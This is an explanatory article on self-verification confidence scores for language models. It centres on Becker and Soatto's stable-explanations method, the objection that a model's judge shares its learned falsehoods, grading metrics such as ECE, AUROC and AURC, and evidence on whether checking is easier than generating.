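# Can a language model measure its own uncertainty by judging its own explanations?

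## How a language model scores its own explanations

A language model's confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by tone. With a good score, a reader can decide which answers to use and which to check first, and a program can withhold the doubtful ones.

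One family of methods gets the uncertainty score from the model itself. As *generator*, the model writes answers and explanations, and as *judge*, it decides whether they hold. This is a form of *self-verification*, the general name for any procedure in which a model checks its own output without outside information. Because the model has no outside facts to check against, it is unclear whether the score measures the chance that the answer is right or only how firmly the model believes it.

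In *Cycles of Thought*, Becker and Soatto (2024) proposed a score of this kind, called stable-explanations confidence. They start from the intuition that people feel sure of an answer when it has likely explanations and no other answer has a reasonable one.

### The procedure

A multiple-choice question might ask what causes scurvy, with the options (A) a lack of vitamin C and (B) exposure to sea air. The computation has five steps.

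1. The generator writes N explanations. Becker and Soatto used N = 5 and a sampling temperature of 0.7, which lets the text vary from one sample to the next. Their prompt calls for the reasoning first and an answer letter second, and they throw the letter away.
2. The same model, now as judge, receives the question together with one explanation and has to say whether the explanation is correct. The probability it gives to "true" is the *self-entailment score* of that explanation, written ρₙ.
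3. Add up the N scores to get z, and divide each score by z. The results are weights that sum to one.
4. Put each explanation into a fresh prompt as an argument about the question, and record the probability the model now gives to each answer letter. This is p(a|q, eₙ), the probability of answer a given question q and explanation eₙ.
5. Average those answer probabilities, using the weights from step 3.

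In one line:

p(a|q) = Σₙ (ρₙ / z) · p(a|q, eₙ), where z = Σₙ ρₙ

Becker and Soatto interpret this as a Bayesian calculation. Each explanation turns the model into a slightly different classifier, and the formula averages these classifiers, weighting each by how credible it is. The weights are needed because a model can easily write an explanation that explains nothing. Their example is the sentence "the answer is always (a)", which pushes the model firmly towards one letter and would be useless on any other question.

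The generator samples the explanations, so a line of reasoning that it writes often will appear several times among the five. The influence of that reasoning is its frequency multiplied by its self-entailment score, so the judge can only partly correct for how often the generator repeats an explanation. Dividing by z also removes the overall level of the scores. The weights are the same whether the judge gives all five explanations 0.9 or gives them all 0.1, so the confidence does not fall when the judge rates every explanation as poor.

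In their experiments, Becker and Soatto attached the score to the model's default answer, given with no explanation and no random sampling, so that every method they compared was tested on the same answers. On average, their method separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the four alternatives they tried. The method needs three calls to the model per explanation, or fifteen for N = 5, and access to token probabilities, which a chat window does not show.

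### The entailment prompt

The prompt in step 2 always presents the multiple-choice question as the premise and the explanation as the hypothesis. It ends with the question of whether the hypothesis is correct given the premise, and the model answers T or F.

The term "entails" comes from logic, where a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis cannot be false while the premise is true. Almost every explanation would fail the test if the term were taken literally. The scurvy question contains nothing about collagen, gums or the diet of sailors, so it entails neither the true explanation (the body needs vitamin C to build collagen, and ships carried little fresh fruit) nor a false one about salt air. A judge that applied the logical definition strictly would answer F five times, and dividing by z would then magnify any tiny differences between the five probabilities.

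So a judge that gives any explanation a high score must be applying a looser test, roughly whether the explanation is plausible given the question and what else the model knows about the world. Becker and Soatto took their prompt from *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (2024), where Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues state that a system that checks entailment uses its internal knowledge as well as the text in front of it. They sorted 400 test items by the reasoning each one needs, and in roughly 30 per cent the premise lacked some general or commonsense fact that the judge had to supply. In one item, the premise describes Brian De Palma as an American film director and screenwriter, and the hypothesis calls him award-winning. The premise doesn't mention awards, but a judge who knows the films will accept the hypothesis.

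The judge needs to draw on its own knowledge more for some questions than for others. In Becker and Soatto's tests, commonsense questions average 151 characters and law questions average 1,233. A law question describes a case, so an explanation that misstates the case contradicts the question's text. The scurvy question contains hardly any text that an explanation could contradict, so the judge has to rely almost entirely on its own memory.

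Becker and Soatto borrowed their check from Sanyal and colleagues but reversed its order. Sanyal and colleagues used it to filter chains of reasoning, with the explanation as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, which tests whether the answer follows from the explanation. They say this removes inconsistent explanations but leaves non-factual ones in place. Answer B follows from the explanation that sea air causes scurvy, for example, even though that explanation is false. Becker and Soatto use the question as the premise and the explanation as the hypothesis, so the model has to judge the explanation's content to some extent. This is closer to what a confidence score needs, but it also makes the verdict depend more on what the model treats as true.

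The wording seems to matter too. Becker and Soatto tried two other versions, one asking whether this was the most likely explanation and one asking whether it completely described the question. With GPT-3.5, neither version separated explanations for right answers from explanations for wrong ones, whereas the entailment wording had separated out a group of the explanations for wrong answers. This comparison is loose because they show the entailment result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the two failures on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

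### A worked example

Suppose the model's default answer to the scurvy question is B, sea air, which is false. The generator writes five explanations. Three support B, and after reading any one of them the model gives B a probability of 0.95. Two support A, and after reading either of those it gives B a probability of 0.10. (The numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

| Judge's score for each of the three false explanations | Judge's score for each of the two true explanations | Share of the weight on the false explanations | Confidence in B |
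|---|---|---|---|
| same as the true ones | same as the false ones | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

With equal weights, confidence in B is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.10) / 5 = 0.61. In the second row, the judge correctly gives the false explanations less weight, 0.3 / 2.7 each compared with 0.9 / 2.7 for each true one. Confidence in B drops to 0.38, low enough to warn the user against it. In the third row, the judge makes the same mistake as the generator and gives the false explanations more weight. Confidence in B rises to 0.80, which is worse than the 0.61 it would have without the self-check.

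The false explanations outnumber the true ones here, so B falls below one half only if the judge scores the true explanations about 1.7 times as high as the false ones.

A weighted average also always stays within the range of the values it averages. If all five explanations had supported sea air, with 0.95 on B after each, the confidence in B would be 0.95 however the judge scored them. The judge's scores can change the confidence only if the generator has written at least one explanation that leads to a different probability for B.

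### Relatives of the method

Several older scores share parts of this machinery, and they are the natural points of comparison.

*P(True)* scores the answer directly, without sampled explanations. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question and its own proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability the model assigns to "true" as the score. In a variant, they first show the model five of its own sampled answers, which helps most on questions with short answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities tended to be near 50 per cent and matched the actual rate of correct answers poorly. Adding examples improved this. On maths word problems, the model judged the whole written solution, so P(True) there comes close to judging an explanation.

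*Self-consistency* uses no judge. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sample many chains of reasoning, forty per question in their main experiments, and take a majority vote over the final answers. They wanted to improve the answers, but they also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winner tracked accuracy closely, and they suggested using it as an estimate of uncertainty. In the scurvy example, the share for B would be three in five, or 0.60, nearly the same as stable-explanations confidence with equal weights. The vote doesn't depend on what the explanations say, so a chain with factual errors can still count toward the correct answer. In one of their examples, the question is whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous American Albany, and one sampled chain reaches the correct "no" using two population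 figures that Wang and colleagues concede are not exactly right.

*Semantic entropy*, from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), also measures agreement, but over meanings. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. If a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the first two answers form one cluster with probability 0.9 because they mean the same thing, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in one cluster when each entails the other in the context of the question. A separate, much smaller model checks for this entailment, but does not check whether either answer is true.

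*Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* (Wu, Yu and Zhou, 2024) describes a method closer to Becker and Soatto's. The model explains its answer step by step, then writes a checking question for each step. It answers each checking question twice, once without seeing the original step and once with it. The uncertainty is the share of steps on which the two answers disagree. Both methods examine the explanation, but Becker and Soatto rely on the model's judgment of it, while this method checks whether the model contradicts itself.

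### How to grade a confidence score

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, two words that many papers use interchangeably. It defines uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions and confidence as the model's belief that its prediction is correct. No answer key exists for uncertainty, but confidence can be checked against the facts. All the measures below check confidence this way, so they need a set of questions with known answers.

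**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model gives a hundred answers a score of 0.8, about eighty should be right. If only sixty are, the gap is 0.2. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is a weighted average of these gaps, and zero is perfect. To compute it, researchers sort the answers by score into bins, often ten, and find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of all the answers.

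A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gets 90 per cent of a test right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, its ECE is zero, but the user can't use the scores to find the wrong answers.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, detects this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. For example, suppose five answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and the third and fifth are wrong. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would leave it at 0.83 but change the calibration. When a judge gives only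 a yes or no, the relevant measure is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers it approves. With a pass mark of 0.5, the judge in this example approves one of the two wrong answers.

The **risk-coverage curve** is nearer to how people would use a score in practice. The system answers when the score is above some threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the fraction of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Lowering the threshold traces out the curve. For the same five answers:

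| Answers kept | Score of the last one kept | Right or wrong | Error rate so far | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | right | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.4 | right | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.3 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The curve can show problems that AUROC misses. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on trivia questions with a small Qwen model and got a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.84. Yet a large group of answers, some right and some wrong, had an entropy of almost exactly zero. A user who wants a very low error rate would keep only these answers, and the score cannot rank them any further.

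Papers usually condense the curve to the area under it, AURC, and here a reader has to be careful, because the name has two opposite meanings. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) follows the usual convention and averages the error-rate column. For the five answers that gives 0.20, and lower is better, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also states. Becker and Soatto average the *accuracy* column and call the result AURC too. The same five answers then get 0.80, and higher is better. Each figure is one minus the other, so nothing is lost, but a reader who sets Becker and Soatto's numbers beside another paper's will take good for bad. (The formulas in their appendix are no help. The one for this area and the one for ECE both appear to contain misprints, and neither fits the size of the values they report.)

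Becker and Soatto also give 1.0 as the best possible value of their version, but a model that makes mistakes cannot reach it. Even a perfect ranking of the five answers, with the three right ones first, yields only 0.87, because accuracy at full coverage is still 0.60. A more accurate model therefore gets a better area even if its confidence scores are no more informative, so areas for different models can't be compared directly. Phillips and colleagues correct for this by reporting how far the area exceeds that of a perfect ranking, here 0.20 − 0.13 = 0.07. But *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reports that several studies have found that this excess still varies with the model's overall accuracy.

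## The objection that the judge shares the generator's false beliefs

Suppose a model has learned in training that sea air causes scurvy. When a user asks what causes scurvy, the model answers "sea air" and explains that salt winds damage sailors' gums. The same model then judges whether this explanation is correct. The explanation agrees with what the model has learned, so the model approves it, and the wrong answer gets a high score.

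The objection has five steps:

1. The generator and the judge are one network with one set of weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.
2. A *learned falsehood*, a false claim that training has made the model assert reliably, shapes both what the generator writes and what the judge accepts.
3. So when an answer rests on a learned falsehood, the judge will probably approve the explanation whether or not it is valid.
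4. If the judge would approve an explanation whether or not it is valid, its approval is no evidence that the explanation is valid.
5. So in these cases a high score shows that the model believes its answer, and leaves open whether the answer is right.

Step 1 is true by design. Step 4 follows from what evidence is, so no experiment could overturn it. The dispute is about steps 2 and 3, which are empirical. A model can hold a false claim along with facts that conflict with it. The scurvy model may also have learned that lemon juice cured sailors, and reading an explanation about salt winds might trigger recall of that fact when the bare question did not. The judge would then reject the explanation. Only measurement can show how often this happens.

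Models have the opportunity to learn falsehoods because a training corpus inevitably contains errors and half-truths, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out. The paper also argues that training would produce errors even from a flawless corpus. Some errors are guesses, such as a guess at a stranger's birthday, and these can change from one sample to the next. But a falsehood that the corpus repeats gives the model a consistent pattern to learn. In the toy experiments of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models of every size tested showed no preference for the truth over a single coherent false rule. When the false examples followed two different rules, a very small model preferred the correct answer in 79 per cent of pairs.

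### What an approval is worth

Step 4 has an exact form in probability. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved answer is correct is

P(correct | approve) = P(approve | correct) · P(correct) / [P(approve | correct) · P(correct) + P(approve | wrong) · P(wrong)]

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a judge approves 90 per cent of those correct answers, the judge approves 54 correct answers. How reliable its approval is depends on the false acceptance rate, P(approve | wrong), the share of the 40 wrong answers it also approves.

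| False acceptance rate | Wrong answers approved, out of 40 | Share of approved answers that are right | Share of rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 24 | 69% | 27% |
| 30% | 12 | 82% | 18% |
| 10% | 4 | 93% | 14% |

In the first row, the judge approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the chance that an answer is correct stays at 60 per cent whether the judge approves or rejects it. If the judge approves only 30 per cent of the wrong answers, its approval raises that chance to 82 per cent.

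The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a right answer start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and an approval multiplies them by the ratio of P(approve | correct) to P(approve | wrong). If the judge approves 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the ratio is 3 and the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. A much stricter judge that approved 30 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones would approve fewer answers, but each approval would raise the odds by the same factor.

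An overall false acceptance rate can hide how often the judge approves false beliefs it shares with the generator. Suppose that 30 of the 40 wrong answers are random slips and 10 are learned falsehoods, and that the judge approves 3 of the slips and 9 of the learned falsehoods. It has then approved 12 of the 40 wrong answers, the 30 per cent in the table's third row, and approval still raises the chance of a correct answer to 82 per cent. But the share of errors that are learned falsehoods rises from a quarter before the check to three quarters among the answers that pass it. AUROC also averages over every kind of wrong answer, so a judge can have a respectable AUROC and still approve nearly every learned falsehood.

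A good average benchmark score shows that the judge catches many errors, but the objection could still be right. Answering the objection requires separately measuring how often the judge accepts falsehoods the model has learned.

### When every explanation is bad

The calculation above assumes that the user sees the judge's verdict. In stable-explanations confidence, the user sees only the weighted average, which discards part of the verdict. Even a judge without the generator's false beliefs could therefore fail to lower the score.

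Suppose all five explanations support sea air, each leading to a probability of 0.95 for B. An excellent judge gives each a self-entailment score of 0.02, and a hopeless judge gives each 0.98. Dividing by z removes the overall level of the scores, so confidence in B is 0.95 either way. Discarding the level is normal in a Bayesian average over a fixed list of hypotheses, where the weights must sum to one because one of the hypotheses has to be true. But five explanations from a language model may all be unsound.

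A simple change would be to divide by N instead of z, so that the confidence becomes the average of ρₙ · p(a|q, eₙ). The excellent judge would then bring confidence in B down to 0.02 × 0.95, or about 0.02, while the hopeless judge would leave it at 0.93. The remaining probability would represent the chance that none of the explanations is sound. But confidence would now depend on the absolute level of the judge's scores. If the entailment prompt made the judge give every explanation a low score, confidence would be too low on every question.

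Becker and Soatto do not discuss this defect, but one of their suggestions for future work would reduce it. They propose using the self-entailment score to accept or reject explanations as they are sampled, to get better ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the excellent judge would reject all five sea-air explanations, and the system would have to sample more or abstain.

None of these repairs helps if the judge shares the learned falsehood. It gives the sea-air explanations 0.98, and they pass.

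### Fixed points that are false

In an appendix, Becker and Soatto give a justification for the self-check that shows where information about the truth is lost. They start from an ideal procedure, which answers a new question by searching for an explanation that strongly supports one answer and would also leave the model's answers to earlier, labelled questions as accurate as before. A false theory of scurvy would do badly under this procedure. If one of those earlier questions asked which cargo kept sailors healthy, applying the theory would give the wrong answer, and the label would expose the mistake.

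Testing every explanation on all the earlier questions takes too much computation, so Becker and Soatto instead measure how plausible the explanation is and how faithful it is to the question, "as determined using the same LLM". They hypothesize that an explanation that passes will do little damage to the earlier answers. But the replacement doesn't use labels, which were the only part of the ideal procedure that came from outside the model. The hypothesis fails when the model has learned a falsehood, because an explanation based on that falsehood seems plausible to the model but would still damage its answers to related questions.

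The same appendix describes the method as a search for *fixed points*, which are values that a procedure returns unchanged. The procedure here alternates between writing an explanation for an answer and choosing an answer based on that explanation. If an answer has only one plausible explanation, and that explanation leads strongly back to the answer, the two form a stable cycle. Becker and Soatto compare this to an expert who considers what would follow from alternative conclusions.

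Vitamin C passes this test in a well-informed model. But a fixed point doesn't require an answer to be true, so sea air also passes in a model that has learned the falsehood. The answer leads to an explanation about salt winds, and that explanation leads back to the answer.

In *False Fixed Points*, Okutomi (2025) defines a false fixed point as an error that is locally stable, internally coherent and confidently held. Okutomi claims that stability and truth are separate properties, so a model's stability under small disturbances does not indicate whether it is right.

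By analogy, a thermostat whose sensor reads two degrees too high holds a room at 18 degrees when set to 20. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the control loop works perfectly afterwards, but it brings the room back to 18 degrees instead of 20.

Okutomi develops the idea with a mathematical model from control theory, in which an estimator repeatedly predicts a hidden state and corrects its prediction from noisy observations. The estimation error evolves under an operator Φ = A − KH, where A describes how the state changes, H how the observations depend on it, and K how strongly the estimator reacts to them. If the largest eigenvalue of Φ is below one in absolute value, errors stay bounded. Okutomi says that such a loop may still settle around the wrong state, but the equations do not quite show this. Their noise averages to zero and the estimator has the right A and H, so the average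 error also shrinks to zero. To settle around the wrong state, the loop would need something like the thermostat's faulty sensor, and Okutomi lists such misspecification among the things the model leaves out. The mathematics therefore illustrates the idea but does not establish it, so support for it has to come from the experiments.

In the main experiment, Okutomi tested whether confident errors are fragile, using 532 yes-or-no factual questions and three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5. Okutomi added a little random noise to the numerical representation of each question, forty times per question, and measured how far the model's internal state moved at the last layer. If confident errors were fragile, the state should move further on questions the model got confidently wrong than on those it got confidently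 right, but the differences were small.

| Model | Extra movement on confident errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | +2.2% | −2.8% to +7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | +6.1% | −1.0% to +13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | +0.4% | −5.9% to +6.9% |

Okutomi had decided to treat any difference within 10 per cent as practically equal. Llama and Qwen meet that standard, and the DeepSeek result is inconclusive. The grouping may also be unreliable, because the confident answers seem to come from a different model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which supplied the answer logs for the study. If so, some of the "errors" may be questions that Llama or Qwen would have answered correctly, which would make any real difference harder to detect.

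In a further experiment, closer to self-verification, Okutomi gave gpt-4.1-mini all 532 questions twice, first requiring an answer to each, then telling it to check its own uncertainty and abstain where necessary. When it had to answer, it got 63.9 per cent of the questions right and 21.1 per cent wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. With the self-critical prompt, these confident errors fell to 6.4 per cent of all questions. But the model answered only 57.1 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy on those was 67.4 per cent, hardly better than before.

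These figures give a rough value for the ratio in the odds calculation. If the model's answers did not change between the two prompts, it accepted about 60 per cent of its right answers and 52 per cent of its wrong ones. The ratio is 1.17, which would raise a 60 per cent chance of being correct to about 64 per cent.

Okutomi then tried a stricter gate, which made the model list specific obstacles to answering, such as a vague comparison or an inability to say what evidence would settle the question. The model answered half of 335 held-out questions, and only 49.7 per cent of those answers were right, compared with 63.3 per cent when it had to answer every question, so the checklist did not pick out the better answers. Very high stated confidence apparently did, since adding a confidence threshold of 0.75 raised accuracy to 80 per cent, but the model then answered only 13 per cent of the questions.

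This only partly supports the objection. One small model filtered its own answers poorly on short factual questions, where it had little text to check. Okutomi did not ask any model to score an explanation, and the noise test concerns the question's representation rather than a judge's verdict.

### Older forms of the argument

Philosophers have long argued about whether a source of belief can be used to establish its own reliability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, compared this to asking a man whether he is honest. He will say yes whether he is or not, so the ratio described above is 1.

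*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines how someone might show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect a track record. A person believes that there is a goldfinch outside the window, someone checks, and there is one. After many such cases, the checker concludes that perception is reliable. But the checker also has to look out of the window, and so relies on perception to establish every premise. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. It differs from ordinary logical circularity because the conclusion isn't among the premises. Using a camera doesn't remove the circularity, because someone still has to look at the photographs.

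Alston argues that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. If a perceptual belief is justified simply because it arises from experience in the normal way, with no strong reason against it, then someone checking perception can rely on such beliefs without first proving that perception is reliable. A defender of self-verification could say the same about a judge that is in fact reliable. But Alston adds that such an argument cannot rationally convince someone who doubts the source, since that person will doubt the premises as well. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he concedes that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same defence, so it doesn't separate trustworthy sources from the others. This concession is serious for a confidence score, because the purpose of the score is to separate trustworthy answers from the others. *Why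 Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that Alston's tolerance of circular arguments has even worse consequences than he thought.

Jonathan Vogel's example of *bootstrapping* makes the fault easier to see. Roxanne drives a car with a fuel gauge. In Titelbaum's version of the case, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, the gauge is reliable, but she has no justification for believing or doubting this. She sees that the gauge reads "full", believes on that basis that the tank is full, and notes that the reading matches the tank. After many days of this, she has a perfect record of matches and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

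Roxanne's procedure is flawed even though every belief in her notebook is true, because it could not have recorded a mismatch. She would have produced the same perfect record with a broken gauge, so she can't use the record to tell whether her gauge works. Stewart Cohen calls the general problem *easy knowledge*. He argues that if people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable, then they can learn that it is reliable far too easily, by using it as Roxanne does.

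The argument applies differently to language models in two ways. First, Roxanne's check can never fail, but a judge can answer F to its own explanation, and sometimes does. Bootstrapping is therefore the limiting case, where the false acceptance rate is 100 per cent, and a real judge's rate may be much lower. Second, Alston suspected there was no way to test perception without using perception, but people can test a language model against reference books and answer keys. A developer can measure how far to trust the judge on questions with known answers, and the circularity returns only where those questions don't resemble the ones users ask.

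The shortest version of the objection is Ludwig Wittgenstein's in the *Philosophical Investigations*, where a man buys several more copies of the same newspaper to confirm one of its reports. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* connects this image to Wittgenstein's point that justification means appealing to something independent. Picturing a timetable can help someone confirm a remembered train time only if there is some way to test whether the picture is correct.

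Sampling a model several times can reveal a random slip, but not a falsehood the model has learned, which will turn up in sample after sample. Similarly, a second copy of a newspaper will reveal that a smudge has turned a 3 into an 8 in the first, but it will repeat any error in the reporting.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters for scores based on agreement. It resampled a set of confident errors ten times each. In models with post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, 68.4 per cent of these errors were rigid, meaning that the same invented name or fact came back. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models, which have not had this training, but 0.51 in instruction-tuned models, which is almost exactly chance. Post-training may turn errors that used to vary into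 errors that repeat. The drop to 0.51 may be specific to these questions, many of which were about obscure subjects.

Stable-explanations confidence samples several explanations and averages the probabilities they lead to, weighted by a judge's scores. When every explanation leads to the same probability, the average equals that probability whatever the scores are. Even if the judge detects an error that all the explanations repeat, its scores can't lower the confidence in the wrong answer.

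## The case that judging one's own explanations is informative

Learned falsehoods are only some of a model's errors, so a defender of self-verification can fully accept the objection about them and still hold that the judge's scores carry information about the truth. Four arguments support this view, and they fail under different conditions.

### Many errors are slips

When a model samples an answer, it draws at random from a distribution over words. Suppose it gives vitamin C a probability of 0.7 as the remedy for scurvy, vitamin D 0.2 and vitamin B12 0.1. About one sample in five will name vitamin D, even though the model gives vitamin C a higher probability. If the same model then judges the answer "vitamin D", that higher probability for vitamin C counts against it. The model can therefore reject the error using the same weights and no new facts.

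In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran the classic test of whether a language model can judge its own answers. They used four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, none of which had been through assistant training. Each model answered trivia questions, sums, maths word problems and small programming tasks, and guessed the last word of passages from stories. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and then asked the same model for P(True), the probability that its answer was correct.

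When the 52-billion-parameter model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, and Kadavath and colleagues concluded that checking improves faster than answering as models get larger. The worked examples improved calibration more than they improved AUROC. Apparently the model could already rank its answers by how likely they were to be right, and the examples helped it assign accurate probabilities.

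Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Judges of all sizes were better at sorting the smaller models' answers into right and wrong. They suggest that a model may have difficulty judging its own answers because those answers lie close to the line between what it accepts and what it rejects, or because it is overconfident about them.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 produces many slips like "vitamin D", so a judge that caught only slips would have done well in these tests. Stable-explanations confidence leaves fewer slips for the judge to catch because it scores the model's default answer, which involves no random draw and is always vitamin C in the example. The sampled explanations can still contain slips, but the judge's weights could reduce their influence.

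But sampling again can also catch a slip that varies from sample to sample, without a judge. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) compared the two approaches on five sets of maths and commonsense questions, using InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The confidence that models stated in their own explanations was high almost everywhere. When the researchers collected several explanations, by resampling or by rewording the question, the explanations agreed more if the answer was correct. A stated percentage is a cruder measure than a token probability, so this result doesn't count directly against P(True).

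In a later test, *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter maths model look for errors in 1,152 steps of worked solutions written by GPT-4. They used P(True), without worked examples, to predict which of the model's verdicts were right. Its AUROC was 0.329, well below chance, so wrong verdicts tended to get higher scores than right ones. Sampling ten critiques of each step and measuring how much their verdicts disagreed gave an AUROC of 0.680. Reversing the P(True) score would have given 0.671, so the score did contain information, but a user who took it at face value would have tended to trust wrong verdicts over right ones. The test covered only one model and one task, and in Kadavath and colleagues' tests P(True) tended to score right answers above wrong ones even without examples.

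### Checking can be easier than producing

Checking an explanation can be easier than writing one, just as checking a solution to an equation can be easier than finding it. Solving x³ + x = 30 takes trial and error or a formula that few people remember, but even someone who couldn't solve it can confirm that x = 3 is a solution, because 27 + 3 = 30. Similarly, a model writing an explanation has to choose each word before the argument is complete, while a model judging the explanation can use the whole argument.

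Researchers call the difference between the two abilities the *generation-verification gap*. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as the accuracy a model gains when it filters its own answers:

gap = J(f[w]) − J(f)

J(f) is the accuracy of the model f, and f[w] is the same model after its answers to each question have been reweighted by its own verdicts on them. The gap is J(f[w]) − J(f). Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and 40 are right. It then judges them, approving 36 of the right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 54 it keeps, 67 per cent are right, so the gap is 27 percentage points. If it had approved right and wrong solutions at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

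Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of several families and had each model judge its own answers. On two maths benchmarks, the smallest models gained almost no accuracy from these judgements. For larger models, the gain as a share of the room left for improvement rose steadily with the computation used in training, provided the judge reasoned before giving a score. With the judge held fixed, the gain shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger, since a stronger model's errors are harder to spot.

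The maths results fit the argument, but the results for four-by-four sudoku and for trivia questions from a collection called Natural Questions are more revealing.

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Gain from self-filtering | Sudoku accuracy | Gain from self-filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 points | 2.1% | −0.07 points |
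| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 points | 8.8% | 16.99 points |

Sudoku is hard to solve and easy to check, yet only the largest models gained from checking. The task has to be easy for the judge itself to check, and Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models lacked the reasoning to apply even simple rules. No model gained as much as one point on trivia. A judge can test the answer to an equation by substituting it in, but checking a trivia answer such as "sea air" requires recalling the fact.

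The trivia result is limited because the filter only chooses among answers to the same question. A judge that gave every answer to a hard question 0.2 and every answer to an easy question 0.9 would help a user decide which answers to trust, but its gap would be zero. So P(True) could still separate right from wrong trivia answers across questions, as Kadavath and colleagues found. The result is more worrying for stable-explanations confidence, because dividing by z leaves only the differences between explanations of the same question, and the gap measures only those differences.

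A model may also be better at checking facts than at producing them. People often recognize a name they couldn't have recalled, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found something similar in language models. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. So when a model has half learned or half forgotten a fact, it can verify the fact even if it can't produce it.

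The same pattern appears in larger models. Asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time. When someone proposed a score, it accepted the correct one 80 per cent of the time and a false one 12 per cent of the time. Its acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a score is correct by 0.80 / 0.12, or 6.7, which raises an even chance to 87 per cent.

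However, the researchers supplied the false scores in this test. In self-verification, the model has just produced the false answer itself, so it already assigns it a relatively high probability. The 12 per cent figure may therefore be too low for the model's own mistakes.

Recognition can also mislead. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models with a new answer to an old question, the models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted it, along with the new one. More reasoning did not help GPT 5.4, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

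The argument is therefore strongest when an explanation contains steps the judge can work through, such as doing a calculation or applying a rule to a described case. An explanation of scurvy consists mostly of further facts, which the judge also has to recall.

### The answer key comes from outside

An answer key can test the scores a model gives its own explanations because the key comes from outside the model. If answers with high scores are more often right, the scores are informative, even if nobody can explain why. The model still judges itself on each question, but the reason to trust its judgment is a track record that someone else has checked.

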